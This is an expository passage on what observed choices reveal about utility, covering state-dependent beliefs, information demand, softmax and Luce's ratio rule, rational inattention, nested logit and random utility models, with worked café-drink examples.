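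Suppose her choices between lotteries would show that her utilities for the three bundles are 10, 1 and 0. The average of the best and worst is then 5, which is above 1, so her utility isn't concave. But an observer who sees only the purchases can change the numbers to 3/4, 1/2 and 0. These keep the order and satisfy the condition, since the average is now 3/8, which is below 1/2. Polisson and Renou show that the observer can always do this by making the gaps shrink fast enough towards the top of the ranking. A finite set of purchases imposes only finitely many such conditions, so some rate of shrinking satisfies them all.

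An economist who reports that a concave utility function fits a household's purchases has therefore learned only that the purchases satisfy GARP. Choices between lotteries can reveal more, because they fix the relative sizes of the differences in utility between outcomes. For an expected-utility maximiser choosing between gambles for money, concavity means avoiding risk, so her choices can refute it. Purchases can also rule out every concave function when the budget line isn't straight, as when a shop gives quantity discounts.

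### Right on every day, wrong in the limit

More data does not necessarily remove the remaining freedom in choosing a utility function. The observer in the first section had the café customer's ranking exactly right but still assigned utilities that drifted towards indifference. Chambers and colleagues show that this can happen even with lottery utilities, which are unique up to scale and origin.

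The customer's lottery utilities are 0, 0.7 and 1. On day *k*, an observer divides these values by *k* and then adds the same constant to all three, chosen so that their squares sum to 1. Each day's numbers correctly predict every choice she will make among lotteries. But as *k* grows, the gaps between them shrink towards zero and all three approach 0.58, even though their overall size is fixed. Uniqueness doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees only that each day's numbers are a rescaled and shifted version of the true ones.

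Fixing two of the utilities prevents this. With water at 0 and tea at 1, coffee stays at 0.7 every day. The observer must still get the ranking right, and for this Chambers and colleagues rely on *monotonicity*. They consider lotteries over sums of money between a lowest and a highest amount. One lottery *dominates* another if, for every sum, it gives at least as good a chance of winning that sum or more. A preference is monotone if it ranks every lottery at least as high as any other that lottery dominates.

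Suppose the agent's preference and all the observer's estimates are continuous and monotone, the estimates reproduce every observed choice, and the agent can report ties. Then the observer can offer a sequence of lottery pairs for which the estimated rankings converge to the true one. If the agent maximises expected utility and the observer fixes the utilities of the lowest and highest sums, the estimated utilities also converge to the true ones.

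Under monotonicity, one choice implies many other rankings. If an agent prefers a 50% chance of $80 to a sure $30, a monotone estimate must also rank a 55% chance of $85 above a sure $25. More generally, it must rank any lottery that dominates the first option above any lottery that the second dominates. Continuity alone doesn't guarantee this, as the first section showed with a utility function that dips near zero dollars. But monotonicity can't always be assumed. Chambers and colleagues note that, for lotteries over places at different schools, it would require everyone to rank the schools in the same order.

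Convergence can also be slow. For bundles of goods, Chambers and colleagues bound the error in the estimated utility, even for agents who sometimes choose against their preferences. If the utility functions have limited steepness, halving this bound takes about 16 times as many choices with two goods and about 1,000 times as many with five.

### Beliefs traded for values

The scratch cards had their odds printed on them, but in most gambles the agent has to judge the odds herself. The observer must then work out both how likely she thinks each outcome is and how much she values it. In 1954 Leonard Savage gave axioms under which an agent acts as if maximising *subjective expected utility*. She assigns a probability p(s) to each *state*, a way the world might turn out, and weights the utility of what she would get in each state by that probability. Savage's theorem identifies the probabilities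 completely, and the utility up to scale and origin, only if a given outcome has the same utility in every state.

*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) uses the example of a woman whose husband lies paralysed by a serious illness. To change the paper's numbers slightly, suppose she is indifferent between buying and not buying a policy that costs $25,000 and pays $100,000 if her husband doesn't recover. The policy leaves her $25,000 worse off if he recovers and $75,000 better off if he doesn't. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must put his chance of recovery at 75%. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If she values it three times as much in that case, her indifference means she puts his chance of recovery at 50%.

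More bets would not settle the matter. Replace her probabilities p(s) with any others, q(s), that give no state a probability of zero, and multiply her utility in each state by p(s)/q(s). Then

q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(x) = p(s) × u(x),

so every bet keeps exactly the expected utility it had. Only the product of probability and utility in each state affects her choices. According to *Local Expected Utility in Infinite Dimensions* (2026), the same holds when the observer sees how often a noisy agent takes each of two bets. The two factors separate only if the observer measures utility in some other way.

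Assuming that utility is the same in every state can also lead observers to assign two different sets of probabilities to the same person. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) describes such a case, adapted here to a currency trader. A euro will be worth either one dollar or two, and when the trader bets in dollars, she treats the two events as equally likely. An observer who assumes that a dollar has the same utility to her in both events concludes that she gives each a probability of 1/2. But a euro buys twice as many dollars in the second event, so an observer who assumes that a euro has constant utility concludes from the same preferences that she gives the first event a probability of 1/3.

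Savage's axioms rule out some kinds of state-dependent utility. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) gives the example of Mr Smith, whose wife faces an operation that he thinks is equally likely to cure or kill her. Suppose he would become more cautious as a widower, so that a sum *x* has utility *x* to him if she lives and √x if she dies. He can bet on her death or on another event, which he gives a 10% chance and which can only happen if she lives. For a prize of 100 he bets on the other event, since 0.1 × 100 = 10 is more than 0.5 × 10 = 5. For a prize of 9 he bets on her death, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 is less than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The two bets imply opposite rankings of which event he thinks more likely, which violates one of the axioms, so an observer can detect the problem.

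If grief would instead halve the worth of every sum, his bets satisfy all the axioms, and Savage's method gives his wife a two-in-three chance of surviving. If he would stop caring about money altogether, the method gives her death a probability of zero. In both cases he thinks she has a one-in-two chance of surviving. Baccelli concludes that even when all the axioms hold, only one inference about beliefs is safe: if what an agent would receive in an event affects her choices, she thinks the event possible.

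When Robert Aumann raised this difficulty, Savage wrote back that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it". The difficulty affects utility as much as belief, because an observer who is wrong about the wife's beliefs will also be wrong about what money is worth to her. The convergence result of Chambers and colleagues covers the agent's probabilities as well as her utilities, but it too assumes that a sum of money has the same utility in every state.

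Researchers have proposed several solutions. Edi Karni and David Schmeidler add hypothetical preferences, which are what the agent would prefer if the states had specified probabilities. Jacques Drèze uses agents who can influence which state occurs. Baccelli argued in 2015 that any complete solution must go beyond choices, but in 2019 he gave reasons to think that choices can be enough under some assumptions, even if the agent cannot influence events.

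Tsakas keeps to ordinary bets but adds a second uncertainty. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial, and his wife knows only that he has a 50% chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which he got, so money is worth the same to her in either case. Bets that pay out only if he recovers therefore reveal the probability she gives to a recovered husband having had the drug. Suppose this is 60%, and similar bets show that she puts it at one in three for a husband who doesn't recover. For these to average out to 50%, she must put his overall chance of recovery at 62.5%. By Bayes' rule, she must then put his chance of recovery at 75% with the drug and 50% with the placebo.

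The placebo figure is her belief about his recovery without the drug, which the insurance policy could not reveal. Combined with her indifference about the policy, it shows that money is worth three times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't. The method fails if she thinks the drug makes no difference. It also assumes that she doesn't care about the treatment once she knows the result, but this is much easier to defend than the assumption that she values money equally whether or not he recovers.

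### Choosing what to know

An observer can also learn about an agent's utility from the information she seeks. *Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?* (Whitmeyer 2024) considers an observer who sees only how the agent ranks sources of information, not how she uses them.

Suppose she wants a weather forecast to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Being caught in the rain without one reduces her utility by 4 units, and carrying one on a dry day reduces it by 1, so she should carry it whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. Now consider the mornings on which a basic forecast gives a 10% chance of rain. A service that divides them into mornings with a 5% chance and mornings with a 15% chance is no use to her, because she leaves the umbrella at home on all of them. She would value a service that divides them into mornings with no chance and mornings with a 30% chance, because she would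 carry the umbrella on the latter. From her choices between such services, the observer can find the 20% threshold without seeing when she carries an umbrella.

Whitmeyer proves that finitely many rankings of this kind identify how many useful actions an agent has and the beliefs at which each is best. No number of such rankings can identify the scale of her utility, since costs of 8 and 2 would give the same threshold as 4 and 1. A few facts about *how much* more utility one source gives her than another would fix the scale.

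Even those facts would not show whether she likes rain. Adding 100 to her utility on every rainy day, with or without an umbrella, raises her expected utility by the same amount whichever forecast she uses, because no forecast changes how often it rains. Whitmeyer shows more generally that a payoff has no effect on her demand for information if it depends only on the state and none of her actions can affect it.

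The table sets out what each kind of data identifies when the agent makes no mistakes.

| Data | Identified | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| All choices among sure options | The ranking | Any increasing transformation of utility |
| All spending plans over time, without risk | Amounts at different dates whose last dollar is worth the same | Attitude to risk |
| All choices among lotteries with known odds, given the four axioms | Utility up to scale and origin | Absolute levels; comparisons between people |
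| Finitely many purchases at fixed prices | Part of the ranking | The rest of the ranking; whether utility is concave |
| A growing, suitably chosen set of choices among money lotteries, given monotonicity | The ranking, in the limit; for an expected-utility maximiser, also utility once two values are fixed | Much of both at any finite stage |
| All choices among bets with unknown odds | Probability times utility in each state, up to scale and origin | How the product divides into belief and value |
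| Rankings of information sources | The number of useful actions and the beliefs at which each is best | Scale; payoffs that no action affects |

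## How softmax turns utilities into choice probabilities

A café customer's mistakes may reveal more than her ranking of the drinks, because people tend to choose the worse of two options more often when the two are close in value. If she prefers tea but takes coffee on one visit in three, she presumably sees less difference between them than someone who also prefers tea but takes coffee on one visit in a hundred. If she never made mistakes, her choices would reveal only her ranking, unless the observer offered her lotteries.

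To turn such frequencies into utilities, the observer needs a formula that links the two. The usual one is *softmax*, which also goes by the names logit choice and Boltzmann rationality. An agent with utility function u chooses option a with probability

p(a) = exp(βu(a)) / Σ exp(βu(b)),

where the sum runs over every option b on the menu. The *inverse temperature* β measures how closely her choices follow her utility. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably she takes the best option.

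### Reading utilities off frequencies

Suppose that over many visits to the fully stocked café, she takes tea 60% of the time, coffee 30% and water 10%. Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels the sum and leaves

ln(p(a)/p(b)) = β × (u(a) − u(b)).

The gap between tea and coffee, multiplied by β, is therefore ln(0.6/0.3) = ln 2, or about 0.69. For coffee and water it is ln(0.3/0.1) = ln 3, or about 1.10. Only gaps appear in this equation, so adding the same number to all three utilities changes nothing. And the gaps appear only multiplied by β, so the observer can't tell a large gap from a large β. If water has utility 0, all of these fit:

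| β | Water | Coffee | Tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.20 | 3.58 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Every row predicts the same choice frequencies from every menu, so observing more visits won't show which row describes the customer. She may have strong preferences among the drinks but choose carelessly, as in the top row, or have weak preferences and choose carefully, as in the bottom row.

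Coffee lies 61% of the way from water to tea in every row, since ln 3/ln 6 = 0.61. So softmax choices identify utility up to scale and origin, just as choices between lotteries do. This requires the customer to make a moderate number of mistakes. A customer who always takes the best drink reveals only how they rank the drinks. At the other extreme, *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that β = 0 makes every option equally likely, so the choices reveal nothing about utility.

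Researchers often fix the scale by convention. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* fixes the two ends of the utility scale, while *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) infers the weights a person puts on several features and makes them add up to 1. With water at 0 and tea at 1, the customer's β is ln 6, or about 1.79. Another customer with a β of 4 on this scale may be more careful or may care more about her drink, and fixing the scale does not distinguish between the two.

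Changes within one person are easier to interpret. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2020) studies choices under different deadlines. Suppose the customer chooses tea twice as often as coffee when she has one second to decide, and four times as often when she has ten. The scaled gap has risen from ln 2 to ln 4, so if her tastes stayed the same, β has doubled.

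Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' version of the formula also allows for a bias that exists before the customer starts thinking. Another customer might choose coffee three times out of four when she has no time to think, because it is at the top of the board, but only half the time after ten seconds. Thinking has moved her towards tea, so they would conclude that she prefers tea, even though she never chooses it more often than coffee.

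### Luce's ratio rule

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave the first derivation in 1959. Under *Luce's ratio rule*, the relative probability of choosing one option over another does not depend on the rest of the menu. If a customer chooses tea twice as often as coffee when a café offers tea, coffee and bottled water, they must still do so when the water is sold out, so they choose tea on two visits in three.

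Luce proved that if she sometimes takes each drink from every pair, her choices obey this rule exactly when there are numbers v such that p(a) = exp(v(a)) / Σ exp(v(b)) on every menu. The numbers are unique up to an added constant, so we can set v(water) = 0. Then v(a) is the logarithm of the odds that she chooses a over water, which are the same on every menu under this rule.

The theorem shows that v describes the customer's choice frequencies, but not that v is her utility. She could instead choose each drink in proportion to its utility, with tea worth 6, coffee 3 and water 1. She would still obey the ratio rule and have the same frequencies, but coffee's utility would be only 40% of the way from water's to tea's.

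Softmax needs the further assumption that the odds depend only on the *difference* between two utilities. Write ψ(d) for the odds in favour of the better option when the difference is d. On a menu of three, the odds of tea against coffee, multiplied by those of coffee against water, equal the odds of tea against water. Therefore

ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂).

If a difference of 1 gives odds of k to 1, a difference of 2 must give k², and a difference of one half must give √k. Because larger differences always give better odds, the same pattern must hold for every difference d, so ψ(d) = k^d. Setting β = ln k gives exp(βd), the softmax odds.

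### Gumbel noise

Another psychologist, Louis Thurstone, had explained errors in 1927 by proposing that a person's impression of each option varies from one occasion to the next. On each visit, each drink gets a score equal to its utility plus random noise, and the customer takes the drink with the highest score. Thurstone gave the noise a normal distribution, or bell curve, but softmax requires a *Gumbel distribution*, which has a longer tail on the high side. A standard Gumbel draw falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)).

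Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out the short proof. Let ν(a) = βu(a), let each drink's score be ν(a) plus an independent Gumbel draw, and let S be the sum of exp(ν) over the menu. The density of tea's score at x is exp(ν(tea) − x) × exp(−exp(ν(tea) − x)). Each other drink b scores below x with probability exp(−exp(ν(b) − x)). Multiplying all of these gives the density with which tea wins with a score of x:

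exp(ν(tea) − x) × exp(−S × exp(−x)).

Integrating over all x gives exp(ν(tea))/S, which is the softmax probability of choosing tea. In the units of u, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β, so a careless agent, whose β is small, has a lot of noise.

Other kinds of noise generally break the ratio rule. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) gives an example, adapted here to drinks. Suppose tea is worth 2 or 5 and coffee is worth 0 or 4, with each value equally likely and the two drinks' values independent. Tea beats coffee in three of the four cases, so the odds are 3 to 1. If water, always worth 3, is added, tea still wins the two cases where it is worth 5. When tea is worth 2, coffee wins if it is worth 4, and water wins if coffee is worth 0. The odds of tea against coffee therefore fall to 2 to 1.

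Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, only the Gumbel distribution always satisfies the ratio rule for both pairs and triples. If choices are only between pairs, other distributions also satisfy the rule.

Yellott also found a weaker condition that leads to the same result. If someone chooses between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then chooses from ten identical servings of each, it seems reasonable that the chance of taking coffee should be the same in both cases. Within Thurstone's theory, only Gumbel noise guarantees this for any number of servings. This makes the Gumbel distribution convenient, but is hardly evidence that anyone's impressions follow it. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention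 to Discrete Choices*, wrote that the distribution had no clear economic or psychological justification.

### A bonus for entropy

Softmax also describes an agent who chooses her probabilities deliberately. *Entropy*, H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a), measures how unpredictable a set of probabilities is. It is zero for someone who always does the same thing and highest for someone who treats all options alike. Suppose the agent maximises

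Σ p(a)u(a) + H/β,

her expected utility plus a bonus for entropy. At the best mixture, shifting a little probability from one drink to another gains nothing, so u(a) − (ln p(a) + 1)/β must be the same for every drink. It follows that ln p(a) equals βu(a) plus a constant, which is softmax again.

With β = 1 and the utilities in the middle row of the table, always choosing tea scores 1.79. The 60–30–10 mixture has an expected utility of 1.40, but its entropy of 0.90 raises the total to 2.30.

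Kang shows that the Gumbel and entropy models predict the same choices, even for agents who plan ahead, so no choice data can distinguish them. But the reason the customer chose water depends on the model. If the Gumbel noise represents changes in what she wants, water was the best drink for her that morning. If it represents misjudgement, choosing water was a mistake that lowered her utility by 1.79. Under the entropy model, water was neither her best drink nor a mistake, because she prefers a mixture of drinks that occasionally includes water. An observer needs to know which explanation is right to judge whether hiding the water would help her, but not to predict her next purchase.

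### When finding out is costly

Matějka and McKay derive softmax from the cost of information. Suppose the quality of the drinks varies from day to day, and the customer can find out about it by asking the barista. She decides what to ask and when to stop, then takes the drink that seems best. The cost of her questions is λ times the amount by which she expects them to reduce the entropy of her beliefs, which is roughly proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions she needs. It isn't worth her while to remove all doubt, so she sometimes takes the wrong drink. If v(a) is what drink a is really worth today, she takes it with probability

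p(a) = P(a) exp(v(a)/λ) / Σ P(b) exp(v(b)/λ).

Here 1/λ plays the role of β, so she makes more mistakes when information is harder to get. Her prior beliefs enter through P(a), the probability that she takes a, averaged over all the kinds of day she thinks possible. If the drinks all look alike to her before she asks, the P's are equal and cancel, which leaves ordinary softmax. Otherwise each drink's value shifts by λ ln P(a). *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) adds that a sufficiently unpromising option has P(a) = 0, so she never takes it, however good it is that day.

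Ignoring the prior can reverse the inferred ranking. Suppose the customer takes tea on 80% of all days and coffee on 10%, but on days when the café has fresh beans she takes tea 60% of the time and coffee 30%. Ordinary softmax, applied to the days with fresh beans, ranks tea above coffee. But the odds of tea against coffee are 2 on those days, compared with 8 across all days, so coffee must be worth λ ln 4 more than tea when the beans are fresh. She still takes tea more often on those days because she expects it to be better and doesn't always check whether the beans are fresh.

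This correction assumes that her beliefs about the beans are accurate. Otherwise, her long-run frequencies aren't the P's in the formula. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models*, study the case where the observer doesn't know her beliefs. With enough observed variation in payoffs and information costs, her choices identify even her prior beliefs, as long as the observer sees everything that affects those payoffs, costs and beliefs. If an unobserved factor affects any of them, this result holds only if her beliefs are close to the truth.

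When learning about the options takes effort, an agent can also behave in ways that softmax rules out. Under softmax, adding an option to a menu always lowers the probability of choosing each of the others. Matějka and McKay give a counterexample that can be adapted to the café. A customer can order a reliable drink worth 1/2, or a special worth 1 on good days and 0 on bad days. If good days are rare enough, she orders the reliable drink without asking which kind of day it is. The café then adds a third drink that is wonderful on bad days and dreadful on good ones. Asking is now worthwhile, and if she learns that the day is good, she has reason to order the special. Adding the third drink has made her more likely to choose the special.

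### Pitis's axioms

An agent who satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms values a lottery at its average utility. If her own random choices counted as lotteries, the 60–30–10 mixture would be worth 1.40, and she should always take tea because it is worth more. Adding the entropy bonus raises the mixture's value to 2.30, and valuing it this way violates the independence axiom.

Pitis resolves the conflict by separating *chance* from *choice*. When the café draws a scratch card, the result is imposed on the customer. When she picks a drink at the counter, she could still change her mind, and Pitis treats that freedom as worth something. The independence axiom then applies only to chance. In outline, the axioms are:

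- *Expected utility for chance*: she satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms when comparing lotteries over fixed plans, and her ranking of plans stays consistent over time.
- *Policy IIA*: the ratio between the probabilities of two options depends only on the difference between their utilities.
- *Value IIA*: the probability of an option depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it.
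- *Monotonicity*: better options have higher probabilities, and improving an option never makes the menu worse.

IIA stands for "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Pitis proves that, with three or more options, an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when she follows softmax for some positive β and values a menu at (1/β) ln Σ exp(βu(a)). This value equals her expected utility plus the entropy bonus.

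Policy IIA and monotonicity give the softmax probabilities through the functional equation above. Value IIA then gives the value of the menu. With β = 1, the full café menu is worth ln 10, or 2.30. Without tea it would be worth ln 4, a loss of 0.92, and without water ln 9, a loss of 0.11. In general, removing an option that she chooses with probability p lowers the menu's value by −ln(1 − p)/β. Pitis derives this by building up a menu in different orders. Starting from tea, adding coffee and then water must give the same total as adding water and then coffee, and this requirement determines the logarithmic form.

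Both steps need at least three options. With only two, the functional equation has no third ratio to constrain, so many other rules that favour the better option satisfy Policy IIA. An observer who sees only choices between pairs therefore can't use this theorem to justify softmax.

Pitis describes Value IIA as new and as "a strong assumption" on which much of the result depends. It is easy to doubt because it implies that a customer who likes all three drinks equally loses something when one is removed, even though she can have another that is just as good. The loss cannot be zero under Value IIA, because it would then be the same whether the menu had two drinks or three, while the probability of each drink would be 1/2 in one case and 1/3 in the other. Under the theorem, she loses 0.41/β when one of three equally good drinks is removed and 0.69/β when one of two is removed. That makes sense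 only if she values having a choice, which Pitis takes as a premise. Two alternative assumptions lead to the same theorem, but Pitis shows that they are equivalent to Value IIA given the other axioms, so they offer no independent support.

This matters less for an observer of single choices, because the softmax probabilities follow without Value IIA. The axiom affects the value of a menu, which matters when an agent plans ahead. A bigger limitation is that Pitis presents the axioms as standards for how an agent should choose, while the observer needs to know how the agent actually chooses.

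None of the axioms determines β, because they do not set the scale of utility. Pitis concludes that any claim about the right temperature "is vacuous without fixing the reward scale".

### Buses and paraphrases

The ratio rule gives implausible probabilities when some options are nearly the same. In an example based on a 1960 criticism by the economist Gérard Debreu, a traveller takes the train half the time and a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus, and he doesn't care about colour. Under the ratio rule, the train and the red bus must stay equally likely, and since the two buses are equally likely too, each option gets 1/3. But adding a bus that differs only in colour shouldn't make him take the train less often, so probabilities of 1/2 for the train and 1/4 for each bus are much more plausible.

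The distortion grows with the number of copies. Pitis considers a language model choosing among eleven responses of equal value, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. Softmax gives each response a probability of 1/11, so the paraphrases together get about 91%.

An observer who uses softmax to infer utilities from choices makes the opposite error. Suppose all eleven responses are equally good, but someone treats the ten paraphrases as a single response and so picks the distinct one half the time and each paraphrase 5% of the time. The observer would infer that the distinct response is better by ln(0.5/0.05) = ln 10, or 2.30 in β-scaled units. Pitis cites a 2023 finding by Xu and colleagues that reward models, which learn to score a language model's responses from people's comparisons, misrank responses in a similar way when one kind has many near-duplicates.

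*Nested logit*, which the economist Daniel McFadden published in 1978, repairs this by sorting similar options into groups called nests. Within a nest, the agent follows softmax with inverse temperature β′. The nest as a whole has the value

I = (1/β′) ln Σ exp(β′u(a)),

where the sum covers the options in the nest, and she chooses between nests with probabilities proportional to exp(μI). If μ = β′ in every nest, this is ordinary softmax. If μ is smaller, similar options take probability mostly from each other. For the eleven responses, with the ten paraphrases in one nest, the nest's share depends on μ/β′:

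| μ/β′ | Ten paraphrases together | The distinct response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 56% | 44% |
| close to 0 | about 50% | about 50% |

The observer now has to decide which options belong together, and can't do so from a single menu. The person who picks the distinct response half the time fits either ordinary softmax with a large utility gap or nested logit with almost no gap. Removing nine of the paraphrases would distinguish the two, because the distinct response's share would jump from 50% to 91% under ordinary softmax but hardly move under nested logit with a small μ/β′. Pitis recommends this kind of test, which checks whether the relative probability of two options changes as others are added or removed.

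Models with costly information can also avoid this problem. Matějka and McKay prove that, provided a traveller knows in advance that the two buses are equally good, he treats them as one option and the train keeps its share. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, finds that when options are costly to identify, choices are drawn towards the most common characteristics, so the number of buses could matter again.

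### What the assumed errors contribute

The extra information that softmax provides when people choose among drinks they are certain to get must come from its assumptions about errors. How much of that information depends on the exact formula?

Replacing Gumbel noise with normal noise makes little difference here. Suppose the customer chooses tea over coffee with probability 2/3 and coffee over water with probability 3/4. Under either kind of noise, these probabilities put coffee's utility 61% of the way from water's to tea's. Softmax's ratio rule then implies that she chooses tea over water 6/7 of the time, or 85.7%, while normal noise implies 86.5%. Yellott notes that Luce had already found the two theories almost indistinguishable for choices between two options.

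The observer could instead assume only that the chance of choosing the better drink rises with the utility gap, in the same way for every pair. Gaps of 1 between tea and coffee and 2 between coffee and water then fit the frequencies, but so do gaps of 1 and 100, because a rising curve can pass through 2/3 at 1, 3/4 at 100 and 6/7 at 101. The observer can infer only that the gap between coffee and water is the larger one, so on a scale from water to tea, coffee could be anywhere from just over halfway to almost level with tea.

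With enough options, the observer can recover utilities without knowing the exponential formula. If the café sells tea in every possible cup size, the observer can look for a medium cup that the customer chooses over a small one exactly as often as she chooses a large one over the medium. The medium cup's utility must then be halfway between the other two. Repeating this with smaller and smaller gaps builds up the whole scale. As Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show, when options vary continuously and utility is continuous, the ordering of utility gaps determines utility up to scale and origin. The observer still has to assume that equal utility gaps produce equal error rates.

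If the noise differs between comparisons, even the order of the utility gaps may be wrong. Tea and coffee might sit side by side on the board, making that comparison twice as noisy as the one between coffee and water. Her 2/3 would then correspond to a gap of 1.39 instead of 0.69, making it larger than the 1.10 gap between coffee and water, but her purchases would look the same. It is a separate question what an observer can still learn when the noise is unknown or when the agent's preferences themselves vary at random.

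Costly information doesn't avoid the problem, since Matějka and McKay's formula depends on measuring that cost by entropy. Lipnowski and Ravid (2023), in *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*, prove that an observer who knows only an agent's information costs can predict almost nothing about how she will choose from a single menu. Nearly any pattern of choices can be approximated arbitrarily closely by behaviour that is optimal for some utility function. If the known cost function is smooth enough, however, the observer can infer from her choices the utilities that explain them, and can often predict what she would choose from every smaller menu.

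Even when softmax is correct and β is known, the same choice frequency can fit agents with very different levels of risk aversion. Let an agent's utility for x dollars be (1 − exp(−rx))/r, where a higher r means more aversion to risk, and let β = 1. She can take $4 for sure or toss a coin for $10 or nothing. If she takes the $4 two times out of three, r could be 0.25 or 0.58. Raising r at first makes her more likely to take the $4, but it also shrinks all the utility differences, so an extremely risk-averse agent chooses almost at random. Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester identified this problem in 2018, as *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) notes. In this example, a second choice with different stakes can distinguish the two values of r.

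An observer can test the assumed errors by measuring utility separately from the customer's purchases. Her choices between scratch cards put coffee at 0.7 on a scale from water at 0 to tea at 1. With those utilities, her odds of 2 to 1 for tea over coffee require β = ln 2/0.3 = 2.31, while her odds of 3 to 1 for coffee over water require β = ln 3/0.7 = 1.57. No single β fits both, so softmax with her lottery utilities is wrong for this customer. Her purchases alone could not have shown this, because they obey the ratio rule perfectly.

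## When the source of randomness is unknown

Gumbel and normal noise predict nearly the same choices between pairs, as the previous section showed, but other kinds of noise can differ more. Suppose the customer takes tea over coffee on 75% of visits and coffee over water on 75%, and the observer has never seen her choose between tea and water. Softmax, which assumes Gumbel noise, predicts that she takes tea over water 90% of the time. Normal noise gives 91%, and Cauchy noise, which produces extreme values far more often, gives 85%. Using this frequency alone, the observer would need nearly 3,000 visits for the gap between the softmax and normal predictions to reach two standard errors.

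The assumed noise also affects the inferred utilities, especially when the choice frequencies are lopsided. In the last column below, water has utility 0 and tea has utility 1, and we assume she chooses tea over coffee 60% of the time and coffee over water 99% of the time.

| Noise | Tea over water, after 75% and 75% | Utility of coffee, after 60% and 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel (softmax) | 90% | 0.92 |
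| Normal | 91% | 0.90 |
| Cauchy | 85% | 0.99 |

Richer data can replace the assumption. If the café changed the price of tea from day to day, and a cent always mattered the same amount to her, the share of visits on which she chose tea at each price would show how the difference in value between tea and coffee varies. Bhattacharya (2025), in *Integrability and identification in multinomial choice models*, derives restrictions on how choice probabilities can respond to prices and incomes.

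Without such data, an observer who drops the noise law can still assume that she has some ranking on each visit and takes the best drink available. She ranks coffee above tea on 25% of visits and water above coffee on 25%. On at least half of all visits, then, she ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, and so tea above water. She could therefore choose tea over water anywhere from 50% to 100% of the time. Economists call these limits triangle inequalities. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) notes that with three options, varying rankings imply no other limits on choices between pairs.

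### A new ranking on each visit

The *random utility model*, which Henry Block and Jacob Marschak introduced in 1959, assigns a probability to each ranking of the options. For each choice, a ranking is drawn at random, and the agent takes the highest-ranked option on the menu. The randomness may come from sampling a population of agents who each have a fixed ranking, or from a single agent whose ranking changes between choices. Softmax is the special case in which the rankings come from adding independent Gumbel noise to each option's utility.

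With three drinks, choice frequencies determine the probability of every ranking. The softmax customer who takes tea, coffee and water on 60%, 30% and 10% of visits takes coffee 75% of the time when the tea has run out. The extra 45 percentage points must come from visits on which she ranks tea first, coffee second and water last, so that ranking has a probability of 45%. Similar subtractions give the probabilities of the other five rankings.

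The model can be tested because a probability can't be negative. Coffee's share must not rise when the café adds tea to the menu. If the café adds both tea and juice to a menu of coffee and water, coffee can't lose more than the total it would lose to each alone, because anyone who abandons coffee when both arrive must prefer at least one of them to it. Each of these *Block–Marschak conditions* requires that a probability calculated from the choice frequencies not be negative, namely the probability that an option ranks above everything else on a menu and below everything off it. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that if none of these calculated probabilities is negative, some distribution over rankings reproduces all the choice frequencies.

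The model can therefore fail, as it does for the customer in the previous section, who violated its simplest condition by ordering the special more often after the café added a third drink. Purchases from budgets allow a similar test. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (Youmbi, 2024) finds that household spending in the UK Family Expenditure Survey contradicts random utility. The same data fit a population in which each household satisfies the weak axiom but need not have a transitive ranking.

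### Two populations with the same choices

With four options, even perfect knowledge of the choice frequencies from every menu may leave the rankings undetermined. Peter Fishburn published the standard example in 1998. Here it is with drinks:

| Population | Half the customers rank | The other half rank |
|---|---|---|
| First | tea, coffee, juice, water | coffee, tea, water, juice |
| Second | tea, coffee, water, juice | coffee, tea, juice, water |

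Everyone in both populations prefers either hot drink to either cold one. If a menu has both hot drinks, half the customers take tea and half take coffee. If it has one hot drink, everyone takes that. If it has only juice and water, half take juice and half take water. The two populations therefore choose identically from every menu, although they have no ranking in common.

The observer can't tell which hot-drink preference goes with which cold-drink preference. Tea lovers prefer juice to water in the first population and water to juice in the second. This matters if the café wants to sell tea and juice together, since that pair combines the favourite hot and cold drinks of half the first population and of nobody in the second. The frequencies do show that half the customers prefer tea to coffee and half prefer juice to water. More generally, by Falmagne's result, they determine the probability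 that the options ranked above a given option are exactly a given set. The observer can therefore tell how often each drink ranks first, second, third or last.

Every failure of identification in the random utility model comes from swaps like the one in Fishburn's example. If two rankings put the same options at the top in different orders, and also order the remaining options differently, then swapping their bottom parts, with equal probability moved from each, leaves every choice frequency unchanged. Caradonna and Turansick (2024), in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*, prove that any two distributions over rankings with the same choice frequencies differ only by a finite series of such swaps. Caradonna and Turansick (2026), in *Identification in Stochastic Choice*, extend the result to several models of bounded agents and to choices over time.

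### Ways back to a single answer

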